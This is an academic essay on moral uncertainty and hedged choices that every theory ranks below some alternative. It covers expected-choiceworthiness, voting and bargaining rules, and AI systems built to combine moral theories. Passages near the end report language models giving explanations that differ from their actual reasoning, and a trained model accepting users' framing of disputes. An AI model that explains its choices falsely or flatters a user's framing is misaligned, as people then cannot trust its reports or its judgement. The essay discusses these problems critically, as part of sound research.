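The sequential argument does not show that intertheoretic comparisons are sound, so a defender can still distrust the calculations behind MEC. MacAskill and Ord do not find any existing account of such comparisons completely plausible. They rely on easy cases, such as utilitarianism and a variant that ignores only Richard Nixon's welfare, which obviously agree about the value of everyone else's welfare. Susan's theories are similarly easy to compare, but many others are not.

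Gustafsson argues that the comparisons would be a problem even if every theory measured moral value on one universal scale. Two versions of utilitarianism could then agree on every ranking, with every moral difference twice as large in one as in the other. The usual arguments for utilitarianism do not favour either version, so any division of credence between them seems arbitrary, yet MEC's recommendations depend on that division.

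Yet he thinks MEC may still be the best approach to moral uncertainty, because sticking to even an arbitrary exchange rate prevents the worse plan. He also mentions the possibility that rationality requires moral certainty. That would remove the need to hedge but, as he admits, wouldn't much help someone who is uncertain.

Refusal also lets a person act on a view she can state. If Susan gives Anne the whole vial, she can say that a chimpanzee's welfare has no moral value, and others can dispute that. If she splits it, she can cite her uncertainty but no moral theory. The philosopher Jacob Ross, whom MacAskill and Ord quote, thinks the central question is which theories to accept, where accepting a theory means aiming to do what it recommends. MacAskill and Ord answer that there is no theory Susan should accept. A defender of refusal could say that this is what is wrong with splitting the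 vial. But if Susan is only 51 per cent confident of T1, she only barely believes the view she states.

Refusal may also protect a person's integrity. Someone who has lived as a Kantian for years may think it a betrayal to trade her commitments against a theory she believes is false. This is a good reason for a person who is confident in her theory and bears most of the consequences herself. It is a weaker reason for someone whose confidence is near 50 per cent, because she would have to switch commitments whenever a new argument made the other theory seem more likely. In Susan's case, one of her patients would also die so that she could avoid a small but certain wrong.

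## Voting and bargaining rules that can also choose it

Someone who dislikes MEC but does not want to follow a single theory could use a voting or bargaining rule instead. These rules can also select hedged options, in some cases where MEC does not, so doubts about averaging numbers across theories do not by themselves count against choosing those options.

### Counting ranks

MacAskill and colleagues compare moral uncertainty to an election in which the theories are the voters and each theory's vote is weighted by the person's credence in it. They do so partly because some theories may only rank options, and MEC cannot average theories like that. They suggest that Kant's ethics, for example, ranks murder below lying and lying below failing to help someone in need, but does not imply that either gap is larger than the other.

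For such theories they recommend the *Borda count*. On each theory, an option scores a point for every option below it in the ranking. The person multiplies those points by her credence in the theory and adds up the results. (They also deduct a point for every option higher in the ranking, but this can change the order only when there are ties.)

MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Julia, a judge who is confident that the defendant is innocent but knows that a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him today. She can convict, call a retrial or acquit. She has 35 per cent credence in a theory that ranks the options in that order, 34 per cent in one that puts the retrial first and conviction last, and 31 per cent in one that puts acquittal first and conviction last. Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she must convict. The Borda count selects the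 retrial, with 1.34 points against 0.96 for acquittal and 0.70 for conviction. They think Julia's certainty that the retrial is at least second best should outweigh its slightly lower chance of being best.

Julia is not hedging, because one of her theories ranks the retrial first. An option that is only second best on every theory does less well under the Borda count. Suppose Susan has 51 per cent credence in T1 and considers only how her theories rank her three options. Giving Anne the whole vial scores 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. Splitting it comes second on both theories and scores 1, and giving it all to Charlotte scores 0.98. The Borda count therefore selects the option ranked first by the theory in which Susan has more credence. The scores would be the same if splitting the vial left each patient with 26 points of welfare instead of 49, because the count uses only ranks and ignores how close splitting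 comes to the best option.

When credence is split exactly evenly, all three options tie. MacAskill and colleagues consider whether the middle option should win as the safe choice, but reject this as a form of risk aversion that MEC also lacks.

With three options, H can win outright only if some theory ranks it first. Each theory's ranking gives three points in total, and H gets at most one of them if it isn't ranked first. The other two options then share at least two points from each theory, so one of them does at least as well as H overall.

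With four options H can win. Suppose a person gives equal credence to three theories, and Z is the favourite of the third. T1 ranks the options X, H, Y, Z, from best to worst. T2 ranks them Y, H, Z, X, and T3 ranks them Z, H, X, Y. Before weighting by credence, the points are:

| Option | T1 | T2 | T3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| H | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
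| Z | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

H wins by 6 to 4, although no theory ranks it first. It also beats each rival by two theories to one, so any rule that elects the option that wins every head-to-head contest selects H. Neither result requires averaging choiceworthiness across theories or assuming that the theories have a scale.

But the Borda count can also select H for a poor reason. Suppose Susan has a fourth option, a clumsy split that spills some of the drug and leaves each patient with 40 points of welfare. Both theories rank it third, below H. At 51 per cent credence in T1, H now scores 2, against 1.53 for giving Anne everything and 1.47 for giving Charlotte everything. Adding an option that Susan has no reason to choose has changed H from a narrow loser to a clear winner. MacAskill and colleagues list this kind of inconsistency among the objections to the rule.

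They would not use the Borda count for Susan anyway, because her theories also specify how much better one option is than another. They recommend *variance voting* for theories that do this but share no common unit. This method rescales the theories so that their scores have equal variance, then maximizes expected choiceworthiness. In Mining Safari, where a rescuer must choose between giraffes and canaries, equalizing the variance over the options doubles Kagan's numbers, just as equalizing the range did, so blocking neither shaft wins when credence is split evenly between the theories.

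### Bargaining without a common scale

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead model the theories as parties negotiating over what the person will do. Each party wants the option its theory ranks highest and rejects any deal that is worse for it than the *disagreement point*, the outcome if the talks fail. The result therefore depends on what the disagreement point is.

To choose among the acceptable deals, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If a person has credence p in T1 and 1 − p in T2, the product for an option O is

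(CW₁(O) − D₁)^p × (CW₂(O) − D₂)^(1 − p)

where D₁ and D₂ are the values of the disagreement point on the two theories. Multiplying gains favours an even division of them. With equal weights, gains of 4 and 4 beat gains of 2 and 6, although both pairs add up to 8.

The product also removes the need for an exchange rate. Adding a constant to T2's numbers has no effect because it cancels out in the subtraction. Multiplying them by k multiplies every option's product by the same amount, so the order stays the same. This makes the bargain less vulnerable than MEC to a theory on which the stakes are astronomical. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor with almost no faith in a religion on which saving one soul is worth vastly more than saving a life. Under MEC, funding missionaries may be her best option, while in the bargain the size of the religion's numbers gives it no extra influence.

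Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the rule to their example in which X scores 1 on T1 and 0 on T2, Y scores the reverse and H scores 0.7 on both. If disagreement is worth 0 on each theory, the bargain selects H at any credence in T1 between 30 and 70 per cent, as MEC does. Outside that range the rules differ. At 80 per cent, MEC selects X, but the bargain is a lottery that gives X a one-third chance and still gives H a two-thirds chance.

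### The bargain over Mining Safari

A weakness of the model is that nothing determines the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several, including the outcome of doing nothing and a lottery in which each theory's chance of dictating the choice equals the person's credence in it. They would pick whichever gives the best results.

Kaczmarek and colleagues leave the exponents out of Nash's product because credence already determines how much each theory's representative owns. In their *Moral Marketplace Theory*, each representative owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in the theory. Representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with each other. If there is nothing to divide, each gets a lottery ticket instead, with a chance of deciding what the person does.

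In Mining Safari, with credence split evenly between the two views, Singer's representative would block shaft B and Kagan's would block shaft A. Without a contract, the result is a coin toss between the two shafts, worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's.

| Proposal | Gain or loss on Singer's view | Gain or loss on Kagan's view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft B | +5 | -2.5 | Kagan representative refuses |
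| Block shaft A | -5 | +2.5 | Singer representative refuses |
| Block neither | +1 | +0.5 | Both accept |

So the bargain selects the hedged option. At even credence, MEC instead selects blocking shaft B if a giraffe's life is worth the same on both views. The bargaining result does not depend on that assumption. Quadrupling Kagan's numbers, which made MEC switch to shaft A, only raises the second gain from 0.5 to 2 and leaves the bargain's choice unchanged. Blocking neither shaft also still wins at even credence if the disagreement point is doing nothing or the worst available score on each view.

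Whether both representatives accept H depends on the same shares of shortfall that matter for MEC. A lottery gives X with probability p and Y with probability 1 − p, so its expected shortfall is (1 − p) × S₁(Y) on T1 and p × S₂(X) on T2. H has a smaller shortfall than the lottery on both theories if

S₂(H) / S₂(X) < p < 1 − S₁(H) / S₁(Y)

Some credence satisfies this condition if and only if the two shares add up to less than 1. The same test determines whether MEC can select H. In Mining Safari, both representatives prefer blocking neither shaft to the lottery when credence in Singer's view is between 40 and 60 per cent. For Susan, the range is 4 to 98 per cent, however she compares T1 with T2.

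### When dividing resources defeats everyone's purpose

Kaczmarek and colleagues developed their theory to defend Proportionality. In Torn Up, where a donor chooses between deworming and soup kitchens, the marketplace divides the money in proportion to her credences. Neither representative can offer the other anything worth having, so each spends its own share, and the result is a hedged division that MEC would not select.

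But a literal division of resources fails in Mining Safari. If the rescuer gives each view half her bricks, she partly blocks both shafts and every animal dies. Each half would help if the other half did not counteract it. Proportionality is based on what each theory recommends for its own share, not on the shares' combined effect.

It is not enough for the representatives to know each other's plans, as the authors' Procreation case demonstrates. This is the case of the donor who is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism and can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or bed nets. If each representative controls half the money, the possible results are as follows, with the value on total utilitarianism first:

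| | Anti-natalist half buys contraception | Anti-natalist half buys bed nets |
|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian half buys fertility** | 0, 0 | 6.5, -3.5 |
| **Utilitarian half buys bed nets** | -3.5, 6.5 | 3, 3 |

The utilitarian representative does better by funding fertility whatever the anti-natalist one does, and the anti-natalist does better by funding contraception whatever the utilitarian does. They therefore get 0 each, when they could have had 3. Following Derek Parfit, the paper calls this an "Each-We Dilemma".

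A binding contract solves it. Let f, c and m be the fractions of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. Since the disagreement point is worth 0 on both theories, the bargain maximizes

(10f − 10c + 3m) × (−10f + 10c + 3m) = 9m² − 100(f − c)²

The product is highest when all the money goes to bed nets, so the donor should give everything to a charity that is suboptimal under both theories. MEC gives the same result at even credence. If her credence in total utilitarianism rises to 70 per cent, MEC allocates all the money to fertility, while the bargain still allocates about two thirds of it to bed nets.

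Other bargaining formulas can lead to hedged options too. In his paper for the Happier Lives Institute, Lloyd replaces Nash's product with a rule that uses only each representative's ranking of the possible deals. It picks the deal that ranks as high as possible for whichever representative likes it least. He applies the rule to a person with 100 units to spend on three goods. One theory values a unit of each at 10, 9 and -10 respectively, and the other at -10, 9 and 10. If the person gives the theories equal credence, the representatives agree to spend everything on the second good.

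### Whether agreement justifies the choice

Bargaining seems to answer the complaint that H is wrong on every theory. Each theory's representative has accepted H, so no theory has simply lost out to another. MEC lacks this advantage. When it recommends blocking shaft B, the outcome is worth 5 on Kagan's view, less than the 7.5 that a fair coin toss would give. Kaczmarek and colleagues also find a good compromise between theories a more attractive response to moral doubt than a good gamble on which theory is true.

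However, the agreement is imaginary. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe bargaining between theories as "only metaphorical", and there is no fact about what would happen if the bargaining failed. A union accepts a disappointing pay offer because it cannot force the employer to pay more. Nothing similar prevents Susan from giving Anne the whole vial. If T1 is true, she objectively ought to do so, even if T1's representative in the model accepted less.

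Consent between people also matters partly because people have claims to fair treatment. MacAskill and colleagues point out that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. They still think that theories without a common unit should have equal influence, to stay neutral about which is true. Neutrality is a reason to use a balanced procedure, but it does not make the result permissible on either theory.

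The gap is easiest to see when a compromise harms someone. Suppose again that each theory gives its favourite option 100 and its last choice 0, and that dangling George's legs over the trolley track scores 90 on the theory that favours pushing him and 60 on the theory that protects his rights. If the two theories have equal credence, a lottery between pushing him and doing nothing is worth 50 on each, so both representatives agree to dangle his legs. But the rights theory required George's own consent, which he has not given.

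The argument from consent now shows only that every theory ranks H above a lottery weighted by one's credences. This counts in H's favour and requires no exchange rate between the theories. But we can make the point without any bargaining, and it won't persuade someone who planned to follow her favourite theory rather than hold a lottery.

### Bargains that end in a coin toss

Often the representatives have no compromise to agree on. In the original trolley case, you can only push George or do nothing, and you have 10 per cent credence in the theory that favours pushing him. One representative gains only what the other loses, so they make no contract. On the first version of the Moral Marketplace Theory, you should then hold a lottery with a 10 per cent chance that you push him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about this result, which one of them finds plausible and another "wildly unattractive".

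Their second version avoids the lottery by selecting the option that would have been most likely to win it, so you leave George alone. But when two theories disagree about two options, this rule has the same fault as My Favourite Theory: it sides with the more credible theory, however much is at stake according to the other.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a deeper worry about randomizing. Their bargaining rule is cautious only about an option's *expected* value on each theory. If each theory values money for its own cause linearly, the rule treats giving 60 per cent of a budget to one cause and 40 per cent to the other as no better than a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of giving the whole budget to the first cause, and otherwise to the second. People who want to divide their donations would not generally be as happy with that lottery. If hedged options appeal because they are safe, the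 rule does not fully capture that appeal.

Yet lotteries matter in the model. Suppose H scores only 0.4 on both theories, while X scores 1 and 0 and Y scores 0 and 1. If disagreement is worth 0 and the parties cannot choose a lottery, the bargain selects H because its product is positive, while the product for X or Y is 0. But a coin toss between X and Y is better than H on both theories. The marketplace version avoids this mistake because its disagreement point is a lottery that both representatives prefer to H.

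### Bargains that depend on how choices are grouped

The result of bargaining also depends on which decisions the representatives discuss together. Jenny must make one choice about killing and another about charity. If she treats them separately, Nash's rule has her toss a coin for each, and the expected result is worth 0 on both theories. If she treats them as one choice, the rule selects the hedged plan, worth 9 on both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that any grouping of decisions seems arbitrary unless it covers everything a person will ever do, which is impractical.

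This was one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main reasons for tentatively ranking bargaining below at least one version of MEC in 2019. In the version published in 2024, they call it an open question which is better. Kaczmarek and colleagues add that versions of MEC that rescale theories to make up for a missing common unit also have a grouping problem.

Their own solution is to let the representatives bargain over any plan the person can decide on now, so Jenny should adopt the hedged plan. This gives a principled limit, but it makes what a person should do depend on how far ahead she can think. Someone who could consider only one of Jenny's decisions at a time would face two coin tosses instead of a plan both theories prefer.

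New evidence makes the limit harder to apply. In Gustafsson's case, a person will read a paper that raises her credence in one of two theories to 60 per cent, then choose between a safe option and a bold one. If the representatives bargain before she reads it, they agree that she should always choose the safe option. That plan is worth 4 on each theory, while a coin toss between their favourite plans is worth 3.7.

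If they bargain afterwards, they have only two options and no deal to make. In the marketplace without lotteries, she will be bold whichever theory the paper supports, and that plan is worth only 3.4 on each theory. Holding the lottery raises this to 3.64, which is still less than 4. To get the better result, she has to keep to the earlier deal after her credences have changed. Lloyd argues against letting past credences govern a person like this, and Gustafsson made much the same objection to resolute choice.

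## AI systems that hedge between value systems

A programmer who wants a machine to allow for moral doubt has to supply a score for each action under each moral theory, a credence in each theory, and a rule for combining them. If the rule is MEC, the machine will sometimes choose a hedged option for the same reason Susan splits the vial.

### The double trolley problem

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) presents an early system of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. This system uses a separate reward for each moral theory, and the designer sets the credences, for instance by surveying the people affected. To apply MEC, the designer trains the program on the credence-weighted total of these rewards.

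This requires a common unit, which Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that utilitarianism and deontology share. They therefore tried two voting methods that aim to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, however large the values it assigns to actions. One is variance voting, which they extended to sequences of decisions. The other, which they call *Nash voting*, uses a separate learning program to represent each theory. Each representative has the same limited supply of votes to use for or against actions. The system weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total. Unlike the parties in Nash's bargaining model, these representatives compete without making deals.

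Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods in simple simulations. In their double trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading towards a group of people. The agent can push a large man onto the track, which harms him but stops the trolley. It can flip a switch that diverts the trolley towards two other people, or it can do nothing. The utilitarian theory counts everyone who is harmed. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, and treats pushing the man as worse than diverting the trolley. With ten people on the main track, the scores are:

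| Option | Utilitarianism (T1) | Deontology (T2) |
|---|---|---|
| X: push the man | -1 | -4 |
| H: flip the switch | -2 | -1 |
| Y: do nothing | -10 | 0 |

Flipping the switch is a hedged option. It harms two people, while pushing the man would harm only one, and it makes the agent cause harm, which doing nothing would not. Its shortfall is 1/9 of the worst option's on utilitarianism and 1/4 on deontology. These shares add up to about 0.36, so it can win under MEC. On these numbers, it wins if credence in utilitarianism is between 11 and 75 per cent. If we treat the problem as a single choice and equalize the variances, the range is about 23 to 88 per cent.

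Under variance voting, the trained agent flipped the switch when its credences in the two theories were fairly close. It almost never did so under Nash voting, because the representative of the more credible theory could always outvote the other. The agent flipped the switch occasionally when the representatives had trained without knowing which theory they would face.

Ecoffet and Lehman regard this as a flaw in Nash voting, and they count a method as successful only if it sometimes selects the switch. Someone who thinks a machine should never do what all its theories condemn would regard it as a strength. But Nash voting has the same weakness as My Favourite Theory. In a single two-option trolley problem, it followed the more credible theory regardless of how many people were on the track.

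Variance voting accounted for the numbers but was sensitive to irrelevant options. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that both theories ranked last, the agent did nothing in many situations where it had previously flipped the switch.

### Combining theories in language models

In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) applied MEC to language models. They trained three copies of a model on examples meant to represent utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and gave the three theories equal credence. They justified this with a survey in which roughly equal numbers of philosophers favoured consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics.

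The combined system matched commonsense moral judgements on 82.3 per cent of test items, compared with 71.5 to 77.1 per cent for the separate models. Three doctoral students in philosophy checked its rankings of 16 pairs of actions and agreed with 14.

These results provide little evidence about hedged options, because a hedged option needs at least two alternatives and the students saw only two actions at a time. The system also divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation across the available actions. With only two actions, this makes the gap between their scores the same size on every theory, so with equal credences the system takes a majority vote.

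The scores also reflect the theories only loosely. The people who labelled the utilitarian examples judged the well-being of the person described, whereas utilitarianism counts everyone affected. The virtue model finds which of 695 character terms best fits an action and uses that term's positive or negative sentiment as the action's score. An action may therefore fall short of the maximum on every score without being wrong under any theory that a philosopher would recognize.

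Some recent work trains language models to apply one moral theory at a time. *MoralReason* (2025) describes training on 680 ambiguous scenarios, with separate utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based reasoning for each. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a model to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels, assigning it one of five ethical frameworks each time. They used a logic program to discard any dilemma in which a single act could fulfil both of the conflicting duties. A dilemma could pass this check even if one act partly fulfilled each duty, but a model arguing from one framework never has to weigh that framework against the others.

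Other systems leave the method of combining theories open. *MET* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to choose how to handle moral uncertainty in a given situation. The model can commit to one framework, compare several, choose the most probable answer, maximize expected value or look for the least harmful outcome. These methods can recommend different actions in Susan's case, so a system that switches between them might hedge in one conversation and not in the next.

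*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets stakeholders rank moral theories in order of priority. A strict ranking cannot produce a hedged option, because a lower theory only decides between options that the top theory ranks equally. If stakeholders rank two theories equally, the planner needs another rule to choose between the theories' recommendations.

None of this work measures how often a system chooses an action that every theory rejects. Ecoffet and Lehman come closest by mapping the credences and numbers of people at which their agent flips the switch. But their map covers only one invented problem and two theories, so it does not show how common such choices would be in ordinary use.

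### Credences that change with the action

A system can also choose an option that is worse than a single alternative on every theory, which ordinary MEC never does. This can happen if the system's credences in the theories vary from one action to another, as Szabo and Modgil (2025) propose in *Accounting for Context*. They argue that a machine should adjust its credences to its circumstances. For example, they think a small robot with little time to calculate should give less weight to utilitarianism, because it may predict consequences badly.

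In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save a store of scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. It starts with 60 per cent credence in act utilitarianism and 40 per cent in a two-level theory, which uses moral rules where they exist and calculates consequences elsewhere. Both theories rank the left room higher. But the two-level theory's score for the right room comes from a simple rule about saving lives. The robot can apply this rule reliably, so the two-level theory gets extra weight for that room only.

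| | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level theory | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes to the room on the right, although both theories prefer the one on the left. Szabo and Modgil defend the result by comparing it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within separate groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a higher one in four of the six largest departments. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

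The Berkeley comparison explains the arithmetic but does not justify the choice. To find out whether Berkeley's departments favoured men, we would trust the figures for each department over the combined rate. By the same reasoning, we should trust each theory's own ranking, and both rank the left room higher.

Having two credences in the two-level theory is also a problem, because whether the theory is true does not depend on which room the robot enters. If the robot's estimate of the insulin's value is unreliable, its doubt is about the facts, and it should adjust the score for the left room. A large enough adjustment could make the two-level theory favour the right room, but then the theories would no longer agree on the left room.

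The method also makes the choice depend on where each theory's scale starts. Subtracting 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores leaves the difference between the rooms unchanged, but the left room now gets 1 and the right room 0, so the robot goes left. Such a shift never changes which action ordinary MEC picks, because ordinary MEC uses the same credences for every action. Unless zero has a fixed meaning on both theories, the robot's choice of the right room is arbitrary.

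### Protection against a single theory's mistakes

The main reason to let a machine hedge is that a powerful system following one mistaken theory could do enormous harm. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a system that follows total utilitarianism and decides to maximize the world's population. A system that also gave weight to other moral views would be less likely to do this. She warns, however, that this first impression may not hold up under careful scrutiny.

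One reason for caution is that maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) can let a theory that almost nobody accepts determine the choice. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2024) describes a firefighting robot with 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in a deontological theory. There is a 50 per cent chance that four people are in the left room, and one person has collapsed in the right room. Utilitarianism scores the left room -1 and the right room -2, while deontology scores them -10,000 and -1,000. The left room therefore has an expected choiceworthiness of -100.99 and the right room -11.98, so the robot goes to the right room, although utilitarianism favours the left.

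The designers caused this by giving deontology such large scores. If they had divided those scores by 91 or more, the robot would have gone left.

Szabo and colleagues suggest replacing the average with the median, weighted by credence. With two theories, this amounts to following the more credible one, so the median cannot select an option that both forbid. With three or more, it can select an option that every theory forbids. Suppose three equally credible theories each score their own favourite option at 100 and the other two theories' favourites at 0. All three score H at 10. H then wins, because its median score is 10 and the median for each favourite is 0. But picking one of the three favourites at random would be worth about 33 on every theory. The median rule is designed to stop one theory from dominating, but it can select a much worse compromise than MEC would.

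Robinson calls decisions like these *morally risky design choices*, contentious moral choices that designers cannot avoid. Susan also needs credences and a way to compare T1 with T2, but they are her own, and she can reconsider them when a case looks strange. A deployed system may apply its designers' credences and comparisons to situations they never imagined.

A hedged act is also more troubling when it prevents little harm. In the double trolley problem, flipping the switch harms two people, while doing nothing would harm ten, which is a good reason to accept an act that neither theory recommends. In everyday choices, where the worst mistake is minor, hedging prevents much less harm and can still produce acts that nobody thinks are best.

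### One policy in many cases

Susan decides once, but a company may install the same decision rule in thousands of hospitals. If a thousand doctors each gamble on a drug for a different patient, about half will guess wrong and their patients will die. Moral errors do not even out in this way, because the same moral theory is true in every hospital.

The table shows total shortfalls for a system that faces Susan's choice a thousand times:

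| Policy | If T1 is true | If T2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the human the whole vial | 0 | 50,000 |
| Give it to the human in half the cases and the chimpanzee in the rest | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Always split the vial | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At even credence, the first two policies have the same expected shortfall of 25,000, but the first has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong every time. Someone who dislikes large risks therefore has even more reason to hedge when choosing a policy than when making a single choice.

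The second policy is a compromise as a whole, but it never involves an act that both theories forbid, because each patient gets the treatment that is best according to a theory that may be true. It would satisfy a critic who objects only to individual acts that are certain to be wrong. On both theories, however, it is far worse than always splitting the vial, and it treats identical patients differently for no reason they could be expected to accept.

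Repetition also makes the moral question more worth investigating. Learning which theory is true is worth at most the expected shortfall of the best available option, which is 1.5 points for Susan. Across a thousand such cases, it is 1,500 points. A company could therefore easily justify research that would be too expensive for one doctor.

### Explaining a hedged choice

People affected by a machine's decision may want to know the reasons for it. Takeshita and colleagues expected that showing each theory's verdict alongside the combined result would be a kind of explanation. But two of the three philosophy students thought the system would not help non-experts, because it gave no reasons for its verdicts, and all three thought it would not help experts.

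With a hedged option, a list of verdicts would be even more puzzling, because it would show that every theory ranks some other action higher. An honest explanation would also have to include the rule. For the double trolley problem, the explanation could be that flipping the switch avoids both the ten injuries, which are the worst result under utilitarianism, and the push, which is the worst act under deontology. This explanation has the same form as Jill's reason for prescribing the safe drug.

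A language model that hedges could easily give a simpler but false explanation of its choice. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) examines models' answers to more than 600 trolley problems. The models' reasoning before answering leaned towards deontology, while their explanations afterwards leaned towards consequentialism. If a system flipped the switch as a hedge and then cited the ten people it had spared, it would seem to be following utilitarianism, even though utilitarianism favoured pushing the man.

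It is also unclear who should be held responsible for the choice. MacAskill and colleagues hold that Susan has an excuse for splitting the vial because she did her best to find out what was right. A machine's designers can claim a similar excuse only if they took comparable care in choosing the credences, scales and rule, and they had far longer than Susan to do so. If they record those decisions, other people can at least check whether the act followed from the stated rule and whether the numbers were reasonable.

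### Doubt and disagreement

Credences measure how likely a theory is to be true, but designers sometimes base them on how many people accept it, and a popular theory can be very unlikely to be true. Szabo and Modgil, for example, treat a population divided evenly between two theories as a reason to give each a credence of 0.5.

Robinson distinguishes two ways for a machine to respond to moral disagreement when applying a single theory is inadequate. In *epistemic solutions*, the machine treats people's opinions as evidence about what is right, and may then apply a rule such as MEC. In *compromise solutions*, it uses those opinions to find a fair or acceptable outcome.

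Compromise and hedging can lead to the same act. In one of Robinson's examples, some people think a law requiring seat belts is morally necessary because it would save lives, and others think it violates people's freedom. A system might recommend a small fine for not wearing one either as a compromise between the two sides or as a hedge because it is unsure which side is right.

An AI system hedges because it is unsure which view is right and compromises because people disagree, so it can have reason to do one without the other. Suppose someone finds a conclusive argument for the seat belt law but half the population remains unconvinced. The system no longer has reason to hedge, but it still has reason to compromise. If propaganda instead persuaded everyone to oppose the law, there would be nobody left to compromise with, but the system would still have reason to doubt that they were right,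 and therefore to hedge.

Compromise between people is also less puzzling than hedging between theories. Groups often settle on something that is nobody's first choice, and their members, unlike moral theories, can agree to it. If the people affected accept the small fine, their agreement gives it a justification that Susan's split lacks.

People can also object to the compromise, and telling them that it has the highest average score is a weak answer. A majority cannot consent on behalf of someone the compromise harms.

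Robinson does not think either kind of solution is always better. Epistemic solutions that give everyone's opinion equal weight may be as acceptable to people as compromises, and compromises may come as close to the moral truth as epistemic solutions. She recommends whichever involves less moral risk in the case at hand, which depends partly on the quality of the information. For example, she thinks it could be riskier to infer people's values about healthcare from their Amazon purchases than to consult moral philosophers about whether there is a right to free healthcare.

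Designers need to decide whether an AI system's credences in moral theories are meant to reflect evidence or represent people, because different criticisms apply. A critic can challenge the first kind by pointing to a bad argument for one of the theories, and the second by showing that the survey left some people out.

### Asking before acting

A machine that is unsure what to do could ask someone. Szabo and Modgil imagine a personal assistant helping Sally choose between holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote. She leans towards Malaga because of its smaller carbon footprint. The assistant reminds her that she has previously preferred better-value hotels, a preference that favours Lanzarote. Sally replies that sustainability matters more this time because she will spend little time in the hotel, and the assistant stores this for future conversations.

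This makes the weights Sally's own, at least for a choice that is mostly hers to make. But it works only if the assistant does not simply agree with her. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested their model on stories about everyday conflicts, each told from both sides. After training, the model sided with the narrator in both versions in 44 per cent of cases, about the same as before. It also became more likely to accept the user's framing. An assistant like this could mistake the way a user phrases a question for evidence about her values.

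Asking usually has a drawback, such as a delay, and it can then be a hedged option itself, like the letter from Susan's future self. Suppose a machine in Susan's position can consult someone who knows which theory is true, and the delay reduces welfare by one point under either theory. Asking is then worth 49 if T1 is true and 99 if T2 is true, for an average of 74. That is better than the 73.5 for splitting the vial, although each theory ranks asking below giving one patient the whole vial without delay. If the delay reduced welfare by more than 1.5 points, splitting the vial without asking would be better.

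If a machine refused any option that each of its theories ranked below some other option, it could not ask for help in this case and would have to gamble on one of the patients. Anyone who wants unsure machines to defer to people therefore has a reason not to ban all hedging.

If one of the theories implies that the people affected are entitled to make the decision, asking may be the best option according to that theory, in which case it is not a hedge. This is more plausible for the seat belt law than for Susan's choice, where the question is whether Charlotte's welfare matters and Charlotte cannot be consulted.

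The people consulted may also be as uncertain or divided as the machine. Their answer could still give the decision some legitimacy, but it would not remove the doubt. Robinson suggests keeping AI entirely out of decisions as sensitive as when to launch nuclear missiles, although she thinks excluding it from every morally contested decision would give up most of its benefits.
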